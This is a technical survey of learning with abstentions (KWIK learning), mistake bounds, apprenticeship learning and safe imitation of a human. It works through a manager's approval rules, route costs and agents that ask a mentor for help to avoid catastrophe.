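The limit on abstentions does not prevent wrong answers and can even force them. A learner for the four rules may abstain at most three times, so it must answer on at least five of the eight possible forms. If the manager decided each form by a coin toss, the learner will get half of those answers wrong on average. A sensible learner would keep asking when the manager fits no known pattern, but the limit prevents this.

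Guarantees that allow mistakes can weaken more gradually. Zhang and Chaudhuri cite a 2009 result by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz for learners that never abstain. If the best rule in H makes l mistakes over T rounds, a learner can limit its mistakes to l plus an amount on the order of √(Ldim(H)·T) + Ldim(H), ignoring logarithmic factors. A KWIK guarantee has no such allowance and stops holding as soon as the target differs from every rule in H, even if only on one input.

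### A limited number of exceptions

One way to relax realizability is to assume that the manager follows some rule in H except on at most l forms. The assistant knows l, but not which forms are the exceptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri call this the *l-bias assumption*, and write H^l for the class of all rules that differ from some rule in H on at most l inputs. The manager's rule is in H^l, so the assistant could use H^l as her list.

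If there are infinitely many forms, a learner that must never be wrong can be forced to abstain without limit, even when l = 1 and H contains a single rule h. Suppose the adversary sends a new form each time, and the manager labels each as h does. When each new form x arrives, both h and a target that differs from h only on x fit every label so far. They disagree on x, so the assistant has to abstain. Without the possible exception, she would have known the rule from the start and never abstained.

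With twenty boxes, she has to ask about all 1,048,576 forms, as if she were memorizing them. Adding more rules to H doesn't help, because the adversary can use any one of them as h. One possible exception therefore raises the KWIK number of the parities of 20 variables from 20 to 1,048,576. Balsubramani calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" because of how many questions it requires on the singletons, and allowing one exception puts a copy of the singletons into every class.

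Zhang and Chaudhuri prove the same result whenever the number of permitted mistakes, k, is less than l. The argument is the same as for the manager who approved every form except at most three.

Randomizing doesn't get around this. Suppose l = 1 and the assistant's expected number of mistakes must be at most 0.05. On each new form, she can predict h's label with probability at most 5%, because this form might be the exception. She can't often predict the opposite label either, because if there is no exception, every such prediction is wrong. Over a thousand new forms, she must abstain about 950 times on average.

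Infinite classes can require still more mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that for some classes of Littlestone dimension d, any learner allowed fewer than l + d mistakes can be forced to abstain an unlimited number of times. One example is the class of rules that approve everything except at most d forms. If the true rule may have l further exceptions, it has at most l + d in total, and the learner must be allowed one mistake for each.

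### What permitted mistakes buy back

For a finite class, the number of abstentions becomes manageable once the learner may make at least as many mistakes as there are exceptions. If k ≥ l, Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm, run on H^l, keeps mistakes and abstentions together to at most

e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)),

where e is about 2.718. The exponent is the one that the earlier bound gives for k − l permitted mistakes and no exceptions. In effect, the learner sets aside l of its mistakes for the exceptions and uses the rest to learn the rule.

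For conjunctions of at most 2 of 20 variables, |H| is 211. If one exception is allowed, the formula gives 1,147 for one permitted mistake, 118 for two and 64 for three.

Counting more carefully lowers these figures. Over t rounds, each rule in H can account for at most C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l) different sequences of labels, because its exceptions can fall in only so many places. Zhang and Chaudhuri's general theorem then limits the total to the largest t for which

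C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|·(C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l)).

This table gives the resulting limits on the total number of mistakes and abstentions for the 211 conjunctions. The first row is exact, and the others are upper bounds.

| Mistakes allowed | No exceptions | At most one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 20 | 421 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 |

Allowing for an exception therefore takes a few hundred questions if the assistant may be wrong once, but more than a million if she may never be wrong.

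### Small errors everywhere

When outputs are numbers, the target might instead differ slightly from the best rule in H on every input. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK definition to allow such approximation errors. They found that an efficient learner under the relaxed definition still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower than under the original definition, even on simple problems.

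The learner for finite classes without noise is easy to adapt. Suppose some rule h* in H is always within D of the target, and the learner knows D. The learner keeps every rule that has been within D of all the outputs it has seen. If the remaining rules' values for a new input span more than 2D, it abstains. The output it then sees is more than D away from the highest or the lowest of those values, so it discards at least one rule. If the values span at most 2D, it predicts their midpoint. The value of h* is within D of both the midpoint and the truth, so the prediction is off by at most 2D. Since h* is never discarded, the learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

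Linear functions are more sensitive. Suppose a supplier sells one item at a fixed unit price, in orders of 1 to 1,000 units. If the totals are exact, the assistant only has to ask once, then divide to get the price. But if small adjustments can put each total off by up to $1, and her answers must be within $2, the adversary can send orders for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 units, and she has to ask about all of them.

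To see why, suppose all the totals so far fit one price exactly. After the order for 999 units, that price could still be wrong by 1/999 of a dollar either way. For 1,000 units, that error comes to slightly more than $1, and the new total may be another $1 off, so the true total could be slightly more than $2 above or below her best estimate. For smaller orders, the uncertainty is larger.

A looser tolerance lets her ask far fewer questions. If her answers can be off by up to $3, she needs to ask only when an order is more than twice as large as any she has asked about, which can happen at most nine times.

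This kind of tolerance helps little with yes/no rules, because a wrong "approve" can't be slightly wrong. For example, the assistant with the urgent requests had a rule that was right on seven of the eight forms and completely wrong on the other.

Other methods avoid assuming realizability by allowing errors. Cortes and colleagues, in *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), describe KWIK as the special case of their model in which a mistake carries infinite loss, provided the learner sees the label in every round. But their guarantee only compares the learner with the best expert, so it doesn't help an office that can't accept a single mistake.

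Ross and Bagnell (2012) take a similar approach to control, where a learner models a system in order to steer it. They use *no-regret* learning, in which the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in the class. Their method finds a near-optimal way of acting even if the real system is outside the class, provided that some model in the class achieves low training error and the learner has data from good exploration of the system. This guarantee applies to overall performance, so individual predictions can still be wrong.

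### How long to make the list

The assistant could add rules to her list to make realizability more plausible. Suppose she starts with conjunctions of at most 2 of 20 variables, then worries that the manager might have more requirements or make an exception.

| What she allows for | Mistake bound | KWIK number |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 requirements | 7 | 210 |
| At most 3 requirements | at most 10 | 1,350 |
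| At most 5 requirements | at most 14 | 21,699 |
| Any number of requirements | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| At most 2 requirements and one exception | at most 11 | 1,048,576 |

At a hundred new forms a day, allowing for up to five requirements could mean 217 working days of questions. If the assistant is allowed to make mistakes, none of these precautions adds more than 13 mistakes to the worst-case total.

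Allowing for an exception means she has to ask more questions, even if the manager never makes one. In the proof above, the adversary had him follow h on every form, and she still had to ask about each of them. She would still have to ask if the forms were drawn at random, because any form she hasn't seen could be the exception.

The essay *reliable prediction*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, discusses a learner that predicts a human's answers by consulting 100 experts. If the experts that have done well so far agree to within ε, the learner gives their answer, and otherwise it asks the human. The learner assumes that one expert predicts well compared with the others, which is weaker than assuming exact realizability. But if all the trusted experts make the same mistake, the learner will repeat it without asking. Adding more varied experts would make that less likely,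 though the essay notes that KWIK learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

Knowing where exceptions can occur helps. Suppose the assistant knows that the manager can depart from his rule only on forms with eleven particular boxes ticked. The other nine boxes can vary, so there are 512 such forms. If she memorizes his decisions on these and uses enumeration on the rest, she abstains at most 512 + 210 = 722 times, however many of the 512 turn out to be exceptions. If he makes an exception anywhere else, she may again make confident errors.

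## Learners that act, and learners that have a teacher

In the examples so far, the learner's inputs came from an adversary or from chance. A learner that acts chooses many of its own inputs, because it sees only the results of its own actions. A wrong prediction can then keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prediction. Li and colleagues designed KWIK learning for this situation.

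### A route the agent never tries

Li and colleagues imagine an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each route is a series of edges, and the agent knows three features of every edge, listed as x, such as (1, 0, 0). The cost of crossing an edge is w·x, where the weights w are (1, 2, 0). The agent doesn't know the weights, but it sees the cost of each edge it crosses. Every route has four edges with features (1, 1, 1), so the routes differ only in their remaining edges.

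| Route | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

The paper first lists the cost of the bottom route as 15, but the edge costs add up to 14, the figure it derives later.

On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route because it has the fewest edges. It finds that a (1, 1, 1) edge costs 3 and a (1, 0, 0) edge costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit both costs exactly and give the middle route the lowest predicted cost. An agent that adopts these weights takes the middle route again, predicts every cost correctly, and so keeps taking that route forever, at a cost of 13 per trip.

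This agent does very well by the mistake-bound standard because it makes no mistakes after the first trip. It wrongly predicts that the (0, 0, 1) edges cost 1 each, but it never crosses them.

A KWIK learner handles these costs the same way as the supplier's prices. Since (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), it can work out that a (0, 1, 1) edge costs 3 − 1 = 2, and so that the bottom route costs 14. It can't build (0, 0, 1) from the edges it has crossed, so it abstains on (0, 0, 1) edges. The agent provisionally treats those edges as free, which makes the top route look worth trying. On the second trip it finds that they are free, and from then on it can compute the cost of any edge.

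If the agent's provisional edge costs are never too high, each trip either follows a cheapest route or reveals the cost of an edge whose feature vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With d features, the agent therefore takes a more expensive route at most d times.

### Known and unknown

Rmax, published by Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2002, applies the same idea to a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and marks a state-action pair as "known" once it has enough data to estimate the results accurately. It plans as if trying any unknown pair would lead to the highest possible reward from then on. Its plan then either stays among known pairs, where its predicted value is accurate, or is likely to reach an unknown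 pair, where the agent learns something. Each pair becomes known after a limited number of tries, so the agent does noticeably worse than the best plan on only a polynomial number of steps.

That number can still be large. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 probabilities to estimate. By the calculation for the biased coin, estimating all of them to within 0.05 with a 1% chance of failure takes 2,258 tries of each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 90,320 in all.

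When Rmax predicts "I don't know", it has no teacher to ask, so it gets the missing label by trying the action. Its predictions can therefore all be correct while its actions do harm. Because Rmax is optimistic about unknown actions, it even favors the ones it knows least about.

### Choosing among many actions

Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, showed that a KWIK learner also helps when there are too many states and actions to try every pair. In each round of their *bandit problem*, the agent sees a state x, picks an action a, and receives a noisy payoff for that action only. A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor faces this problem. The average payoff f(x, a) lies between 0 and 1, and f belongs to a known class. The agent's *regret* is the expected total by which its payoffs fall short of the best action's payoff in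 each round. The aim is for the average regret per round to shrink to zero for any sequence of states.

Their algorithm combines a KWIK learner for f with an optimizer. For a fixed state, the optimizer can find a nearly best action by querying the approximate payoffs of a series of actions. It can't query the real environment because the state changes after every action, so the KWIK learner predicts the payoffs instead. If the learner makes a prediction for every query, the agent takes the action the optimizer chooses. If the learner abstains on an action, the agent takes that action and passes the observed payoff to the learner.

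A round with an abstention costs at most 1 in regret, and any other round costs at most ε unless the learner fails. The average regret over T rounds is therefore at most

B(ε, δ)/T + ε + δ,

where B is the KWIK learner's bound on abstentions. Amin (2015), in *New Models and Algorithms for Bandits and Markets*, gives the resulting rates. If B grows as 1/ε, total regret grows as √T, and if B grows as 1/ε², total regret grows as T^(2/3). For linear functions with noisy outputs, Li and colleagues cite a bound that grows as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. The average regret then falls only as T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds.

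The reduction works because a KWIK learner needs a label only after it abstains. In a single round, the optimizer may query the learner about hundreds of actions, but the agent takes only one. A learner that needs to be corrected after each mistake would miss most of those corrections, because feedback is available only for the action taken.

### Why a weaker learner isn't enough

Abernethy and colleagues also studied a version in which new actions arrive over time, each with its own payoff function. The agent runs a KWIK learner for each action. If any learner abstains, the agent takes that learner's action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. The average regret shrinks to zero if the number of actions grows slightly more slowly than the number of rounds.

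A simulation of this used states and actions described by ten numbers each. In a run of 1,000 rounds with six new actions, the agent only explored for about the first 200 rounds. In a separate run of 25,000 rounds with 27 new actions, it was choosing by predicted payoff more than 80% of the time, and its performance fell short of the best possible by no more than the learner's error tolerance.

The singletons show what happens without KWIK learnability. Suppose an office has 100 specialists, each of whom can do exactly one kind of job, and an assistant has to assign the jobs. A mistake-bound learner can predict that a given specialist will fail at every job and be wrong at most once. But these predictions don't help the assistant decide whom to choose for a job.

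The adversary sends the same kind of job until the learner finds the right specialist, then moves on to the next kind. With 100 specialists, the first kind takes her 50.5 attempts on average, the second takes 50, and so on. She needs about 2,575 rounds in total and succeeds in only 100 of them, while someone who already knew which specialist handles each kind would succeed every time. With r specialists, she needs about r²/4 rounds for r successes. Her average regret stays high even though the number of actions grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. More computing power wouldn't help her.

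For the original version, where all the actions are available from the start, the impossibility result rests on cryptography. It uses a family of *trapdoor functions*, each with a public and a private key. A function h in the family maps d-bit numbers to d-bit numbers. The exact assumption has two parts:

- Anyone with the public key can compute h quickly.
- Suppose k is a uniformly random number. No efficient randomized algorithm that has only the public key and h(k) can find a number a with h(a) = h(k), except with a probability smaller than 1/q(d) for every polynomial q.

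For some families, the second part follows from the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

The states are numbers, and so are all the actions except one special action. An ordinary action a gives a reward of 1 in state x if h(a) = x, and 0 otherwise. The special action gives a reward of 0.5/(1 + k), where k is the number that h maps to x, or 0 if there is no such number. The last digits of every reward encode the public key, which hardly changes the reward's value.

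Predicting these payoffs is easy. After one round the learner has read the public key, so for any ordinary action it can check whether h(a) = x. For the special action it predicts essentially zero unless it has seen that state before. Different states have different values of k, so these errors add up to at most ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is about 7 in total over a million rounds. Finding the best action for one fixed state is also easy, because the learner can take the special action, learn k from the payoff, and then take action k.

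In the bandit problem, however, the special action reveals the right answer only after the round is over, when the state has changed, and it usually earns almost no reward. To do well, the agent would have to invert h on each new state. Abernethy and colleagues prove that an efficient agent with regret below T/2 could be used to break the trapdoor function. The codebreaker gives the agent states h(k) for values of k she picked herself, so she can work out the rewards, and at a random round she gives it the value she wants to invert.

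This second construction relies on exact payoffs. The optimizer in the positive result must work with answers that are off by up to ε, and errors of any ordinary size would prevent the special action from revealing k. The specialists example doesn't have this weakness.

### A teacher who demonstrates

An agent cannot efficiently learn on its own to open a lock that has 20 switches and only one correct setting. This is the singleton problem again, so with a KWIK learner the agent may have to try all 1,048,576 settings. A mistake-bound learner predicts that every setting will fail, which gives the agent no reason to try any. But if the agent watches someone open the lock once, it learns the combination.

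*Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) uses this example to show how much a teacher can add. It extends a method by Abbeel and Ng, which the blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* outlines. In Abbeel and Ng's method, a human first controls the machine to produce data. The program builds a model from the data, uses the model to plan, and adds new experience to the data whenever the plan works badly.

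In the extended protocol, the agent acts for one *episode* of limited length. If the teacher thinks she could have done better, she demonstrates from the same starting state, and the agent sees her states, actions and rewards. This *trace* is *valid* if the teacher's way of acting has an expected value more than ε above the agent's. The agent may eventually outperform its teacher, because it learns how the world works and doesn't just copy her.

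By their Theorem 1, an agent that can learn the transitions and rewards with a polynomial number of mistakes needs only a polynomial number of valid traces, with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels may be noisy, and the theorem covers every efficiently KWIK-learnable class and every noise-free class with an efficient mistake-bound learner.

In the proof, the agent follows the plan that has the highest predicted value under its model. If the plan's real value differs from the prediction, the agent is likely to reach a step that the model gets wrong. If the prediction is accurate but the teacher does much better, the model's predicted value for the teacher's plan must be too low, because it is no higher than the predicted value for the agent's own plan. The teacher's trace is then likely to contain a step that the model gets wrong. Each such step uses up one of the limited number of mistakes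 the learner can make. If neither case holds, the agent already does about as well as the teacher.

In the navigation example, the agent that was stuck on the middle route correctly predicts a cost of 13 for that route and expects the top route to cost 14. When a teacher takes the top route at a cost of 12, the agent sees that the (0, 0, 1) edges have zero cost and that its prediction of 14 was a mistake. It could never have made this mistake alone, because it would have kept taking the middle route.

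### Conjunctions with a teacher

Conjunctions come up here because many actions work only when several conditions hold. For example, a robot can put a block down somewhere only if it is holding the block and the destination is clear. Without a teacher, a KWIK learner may have to abstain exponentially many times when learning such conjunctions.

The mistake-bound learner keeps a list of possible requirements, as the assistant did, and can shorten it only when an action succeeds. The teacher's traces supply those successes. The learner needs at most n traces for each action if each action has n possible conditions. At first the list may be so strict that no plan seems to work, so the agent acts at random until the episode ends. Its poor performance prompts the teacher to demonstrate.

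Walsh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world with three blocks, where the agent knew the possible effects of each action but not their conditions or probabilities. With an optimal teacher, the agent learned the conditions from one trace, or from two traces when there were four blocks. A KWIK learner without a teacher needed far more exploration. The agent still learned to act optimally when the teacher used unreliable actions half the time.

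In a simulated taxi task on a 5 × 5 grid, the agent learned to act optimally sooner than the leading KWIK-based method, using four to seven traces per trial. A Lego robot also performed a version of this task. It needed 5 traces and 159 steps when it was told how the walls behave, and 10 traces and 516 steps when it had to learn that too. These results show that the method runs in practice, but they provide little evidence about larger tasks because the problems were small and the designers supplied much of the structure.

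### Exploring alone where possible

A purely mistake-bound agent wastes its teacher's time. It stays with what the teacher has shown it, so it needs demonstrations even of things it could easily have found out by itself. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore let the learner both abstain and make mistakes, as Sayedi and colleagues did, with a polynomial limit on each. The agent trusts the learner's predictions and, where the learner abstains, explores optimistically, as in Rmax.

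The teacher also has to know when not to intervene. Suppose an action works if at least one of several conditions holds. Sayedi and colleagues' learner for disjunctions predicts success when it is unsure, so the agent tries the action, fails, and learns from the failure. A teacher who saw these failures would step in, but the agent would learn nothing from her successful demonstrations.

To prevent this, the agent announces the value it expects to achieve before each episode. The teacher demonstrates only if that value is clearly below what she would achieve herself. For example, if her expected value is 10 and ε is 1, she might demonstrate when the agent announces less than 9.5. An overconfident agent gets no demonstration and learns from its own experience that its estimate was too high.

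Their Theorem 2 bounds the number of traces by a polynomial in which only *pessimistic* mistakes count, meaning those that make the agent undervalue some way of acting. Between traces, the agent performs much worse than the teacher on only a polynomial number of steps. The agent can correct optimistic mistakes without a teacher, because it acts on them and sees the result. Pessimistic mistakes resemble the wrong refusals in apple tasting, where the learner never sees the label that would correct it.

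In a blocks world with unreliable actions, the combined learner usually needed one trace to learn the conditions and then learned the probabilities by itself. It received a later trace in only two of 30 trials, whereas the mistake-bound learner kept receiving traces for several episodes. The KWIK learner received none because it always predicted that it would do well, and it spent its time testing possible conditions.

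In a second simulation, the agent lost points while a monster was alive and gained points for picking berries. The teacher hunted well but ignored the berries. The mistake-bound agent learned to hunt but rarely picked berries, and the KWIK agent spent most of its time exploring. The combined agent found the berries on its own, learned to hunt from the teacher, and overtook the mistake-bound agent between the fifth and tenth episodes.

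### What a teacher's guarantee allows

With a teacher, mistake-bound learning is enough to limit the number of poor episodes, but the agent still takes wrong actions. In the 2010 protocol, the teacher gives a demonstration only after the agent has done badly, and the agent may do badly on purpose, by acting at random, to get one. In the 2011 protocol, the teacher can step in before an episode but deliberately lets an overconfident agent fail.

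Both protocols also start each episode afresh, so if the robot drives off a table, someone has to put it back before the next trace is useful. The guarantees therefore suit tasks where a failed attempt does little harm, and don't cover an imitator that must never act wrongly.

An agent can manage with even less if it copies the teacher's actions. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, treat copying as a classification problem. If the learned classifier has error rate ε, the agent's expected value is below the teacher's by at most order √ε, or order ε if the teacher is close to optimal. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% shrinks the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Both bounds concern expected value, so the agent may still occasionally take an action the teacher never would.

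## What follows for an imitator of a human that must never be wrong

Suppose a program takes over the assistant's job. It may refer a case to the manager when it is unsure what he would do, but whenever it acts, it must do what he would have done. This is a KWIK learning problem. The inputs are the situations the program encounters, the target is what the manager would do in each, and an abstention refers the case to the manager, who decides it himself.

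Here, an act is wrong if it differs from the human's. If the manager approves a purchase that he should refuse, a perfect imitator approves it too.

### The argument for pessimism

Suppose the form has a box for each of twenty conditions, and the manager approves a request only if certain of these conditions hold. The argument that an imitator can't learn his rule safely in a reasonable time has five premises:

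1. The imitator has to consider every possible list of required conditions, and perhaps isolated exceptions as well.
2. Requests may arrive in the worst possible order.
3. The imitator may not act wrongly even once.
4. The manager follows a fixed rule, and it is one of those the imitator considers.
5. The manager answers questions only about the request at hand.

The proof for monotone conjunctions implies that the imitator may have to ask the manager 1,048,575 questions, or 1,048,576 if the manager might make one exception. At a hundred new forms a day, this would take almost 42 years. By then the manager would have decided nearly every possible form himself, and the imitator would have handled only repeats of forms he had already decided.

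The counting is correct, so the argument can fail only if one of its premises doesn't hold for the human, the requests or the job.

### Which rules are possible and which requests arrive

A shorter list of possible rules greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the manager never requires more than two conditions, 210 questions are enough. But someone has to know this about him, and a short list is hardest to justify for judgments that nobody has managed to write down, which is where an imitator is most useful.

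Random requests also help with some rules. When the manager had a single spending limit, an assistant who had to be certain asked at most about 28 questions in a million random requests. A result proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) implies that this advantage disappears if the manager also has a lower limit.

Suppose a million requests arrive with prices spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 31,600 equal sections. The manager approves prices in just one section, picked at random. An imitator that asks at most 1,000 questions has about a 3% chance of asking about a price in that section, yet about 32 of the requests will fall there. The imitator is wrong if it refuses any of them, and if it approves requests in a section it hasn't asked about, that section is almost certainly the wrong one. It therefore has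 about a 97% chance of making at least one mistake. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of requests, the chance of a mistake approaches 1 for the worst choice of limits.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) allows some mistakes and doesn't assume the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. For any class of VC dimension d and any α between 0 and 1, it gives an algorithm that makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes over T rounds. The algorithm abstains on the order of d²·T^(1−α) times, ignoring logarithms. These bounds apply when the adversary chooses its strategy in advance.

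With α = 1/4, both numbers grow as T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds before multiplying by d². With α = 0, the number of mistakes stays bounded, but the bound on abstentions allows abstaining every time. The paper proves that every algorithm must sometimes make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) abstentions. An imitator that keeps its mistakes close to zero in this setting may therefore have to ask about a large share of all requests.

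### A human who is not perfectly consistent

Assuming that the manager follows a fixed rule on the imitator's list helps the imitator. Without that assumption, the imitator needs at least as many questions, and its confident answers can be wrong, as they were when the manager turned out to refuse urgent requests. The conclusion also makes the assumption less plausible, because few managers keep to one rule for 42 years, and one who has to answer a hundred questions a day may start to answer carelessly.

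*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the fixed rule with a human who may act partly at random. The imitator has a list of models of the human, each giving a probability for every action in every situation. It starts with a weight on each model and updates the weights whenever the human acts.

Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action, and it asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two models, and one assigns a 90% chance that the manager approves a request rather than refusing it, while the other assigns 70%. The imitator approves with probability 70%, refuses with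 probability 10%, and asks with probability 20%.

If the true model starts with weight w, the imitator keeps it throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it keeps the true model, the imitator never takes an action that the human had no chance of taking, because that model gives the action zero probability. Events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that nobody's reactions depend on who chose the earlier actions. However, the bound on their probability shrinks slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of a logarithm.

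The questions become rarer over time. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the cubes of the imitator's chances of asking, added up over all steps, come to at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³

on average. These guarantees hold in any environment, including one that never resets, and the human's behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far.

This approach allows a random human and a small chance of failure but keeps the other premises, so the pessimistic conclusion still holds. Suppose the imitator gives equal weight to the 2^20 possible lists of conditions and accepts a failure probability of 5%, so α = w/20. The lists that fit the manager's answers all have equal weight, and α is small enough that the imitator keeps them all. If two of them disagree on a request, the lowest probability they give each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. It is then running enumeration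 and may ask 1,048,575 questions. Cohen and colleagues recognize this kind of worst case, in which the imitator excludes models one by one, and call the bound's dependence on w a weakness.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) treats the human's answers as noisy suggestions that only correlate with the best action. It also shows that an imitator that learns only from recorded demonstrations can need exponentially more data, in the length of the task, than one that can ask the human while it acts.

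### Hypothetical questions

The imitator's 1,048,575 questions drop to 20 if the manager is willing to answer questions about requests that nobody has made.

The imitator asks about the 20 forms that meet all but one condition. The manager refuses such a form exactly when he requires the unmet condition, so the 20 answers determine his rule. No method can guarantee finding the rule with fewer questions, because 19 yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^19 rules, and there are 2^20.

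Hypothetical questions don't help with every class. If the manager approves exactly one form, Angluin's argument shows that the imitator may still need 2^20 − 1 questions. If he might make an isolated exception, the imitator still has to ask about every form.

If the manager can also require a condition to be absent, the imitator may have to try almost every form before it finds one he approves. But if he shows it one approved form, it needs only twenty more questions. It changes one box at a time on that form and asks whether he would still approve. He requires the original setting of a box exactly when changing it makes him refuse.

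This table gives the most questions the imitator may need when no wrong act is allowed.

| What the manager's rule might be | Questions about requests that arrive | Hypothetical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any list of required conditions | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| The same, with one possible exception | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Conditions required to be present or absent | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| Exactly one approved form | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
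| One of 2^20 spending limits | 1,048,575 | 20 |

Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, teach a program a task with many steps by letting it ask an expert hypothetical questions. The program explores a simulator, selects individual states and asks what to do in them. Cohen and colleagues compare the number of labels this takes with an earlier method that watches whole demonstrations. For a task with T steps and a permitted error rate of ε, the number falls from order T³/ε to order T·log(T³/ε). With 100 steps and ε = 5%, it falls from 20 million to about 1,700, ignoring constant factors. The program may still make errors, so the result also relaxes the requirement that the imitator never act wrongly.

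Nagarajan and Ravindran object in *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner often can't choose states freely, because some of them may be impossible and it may not know which. For example, a form can't be both "paid in cash" and "paid by card", so asking about a form that meets every condition except "urgent" might make no sense. The manager's answers are also useful only if he would do what he says he would.

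A manager who understands his own rule could answer broader questions. If he approves exactly one form, the imitator could ask whether each box on that form is ticked, and would know the form after twenty answers. But people can't always describe how they decide. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a travel agent who recommends restaurants by intuition. She can answer questions about particular clients and evenings, but couldn't write down the probabilities behind her choices.

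### Errors that do little harm

In many jobs, some wrong acts are acceptable. If only wrong approvals do harm, the imitator can refuse whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most 20 wrong refusals if it finds out about each one. This works for purchases, which can usually wait, but a self-driving car in the fast lane can't make itself safe by doing nothing.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has a safe default but no human to ask. In each round the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it was given in advance. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. If it does nothing, it doesn't find out what would have happened.

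The agent has to be cautious from the start. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't always enough, because if every situation is very far from the familiar one, the agent can't tell whether the policy is always good or disastrous without risking a disastrous loss. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only in a region around the familiar situation. If the situations come at random from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round, compared with the best choices, shrinks to zero. It still makes mistakes, but it limits the loss from each one.

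Plaut and colleagues limit the harm in a similar way when there is a human to ask, whom they call a mentor. They want their agent to avoid only *catastrophes*, meaning harm that nobody can repair, and to do so over the whole run nearly as well as the mentor would. They assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r from the current one, it adds at most L·r to the chance of catastrophe in that round, where L is a constant.

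A spending limit shows how this helps. Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and L = 1, so a purchase slightly over the limit is only slightly dangerous. One of the paper's algorithms divides the price range into narrow intervals. The first time a price falls in an interval, the algorithm queries the manager, and it then copies his answer for other prices there. If prices often fall in the same interval, the algorithm splits it in half and queries him again in any half where it has no answer yet.

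To handle a million requests in any order, the learner can start with 20,000 intervals and split each one after 50 uses. It then asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 1% to the total chance of catastrophe. If it had to match the manager exactly at every price, there would be no limit on the number of questions it might ask.

Their main algorithm handles situations described by n numbers. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of finite Littlestone dimension, though finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too heavily on a small set. The agent mostly follows a standard online learner, but it asks the mentor for help when it has never seen him take its intended action in a similar situation. The online learner makes few mistakes, and asking for help limits the harm from each.

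If one number describes each situation and the agent plays a million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the class. Each mistake adds at most 1/10,000 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1%. With twenty numbers, the same formulas give about 845,000 questions and an added risk of 71%. Local generalization isn't enough if the mentor's policy is unrestricted. In the worst case, an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, because the small risks add up.

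This method doesn't help with the twenty conditions. Any two different forms are at least 1 apart, and the algorithm treats forms as similar only if they are closer than that. It therefore has to query every new form, which is memorization. The spending limit is easier because a small error in the price does little harm, whereas one unmet condition can make a safe request disastrous.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents whose actions determine which situations they meet next. Suppose one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting ruin. An agent without help can only guess between them, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. The paper proves that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward per round as the mentor, while the rate at which it asks for help falls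 to zero.

They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't practical yet. Even with better formulas, an agent that describes each situation with twenty numbers would still ask about 720,000 questions over a million rounds. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar situations are, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem. They expect that an initial set of demonstrations could significantly reduce the number of questions.

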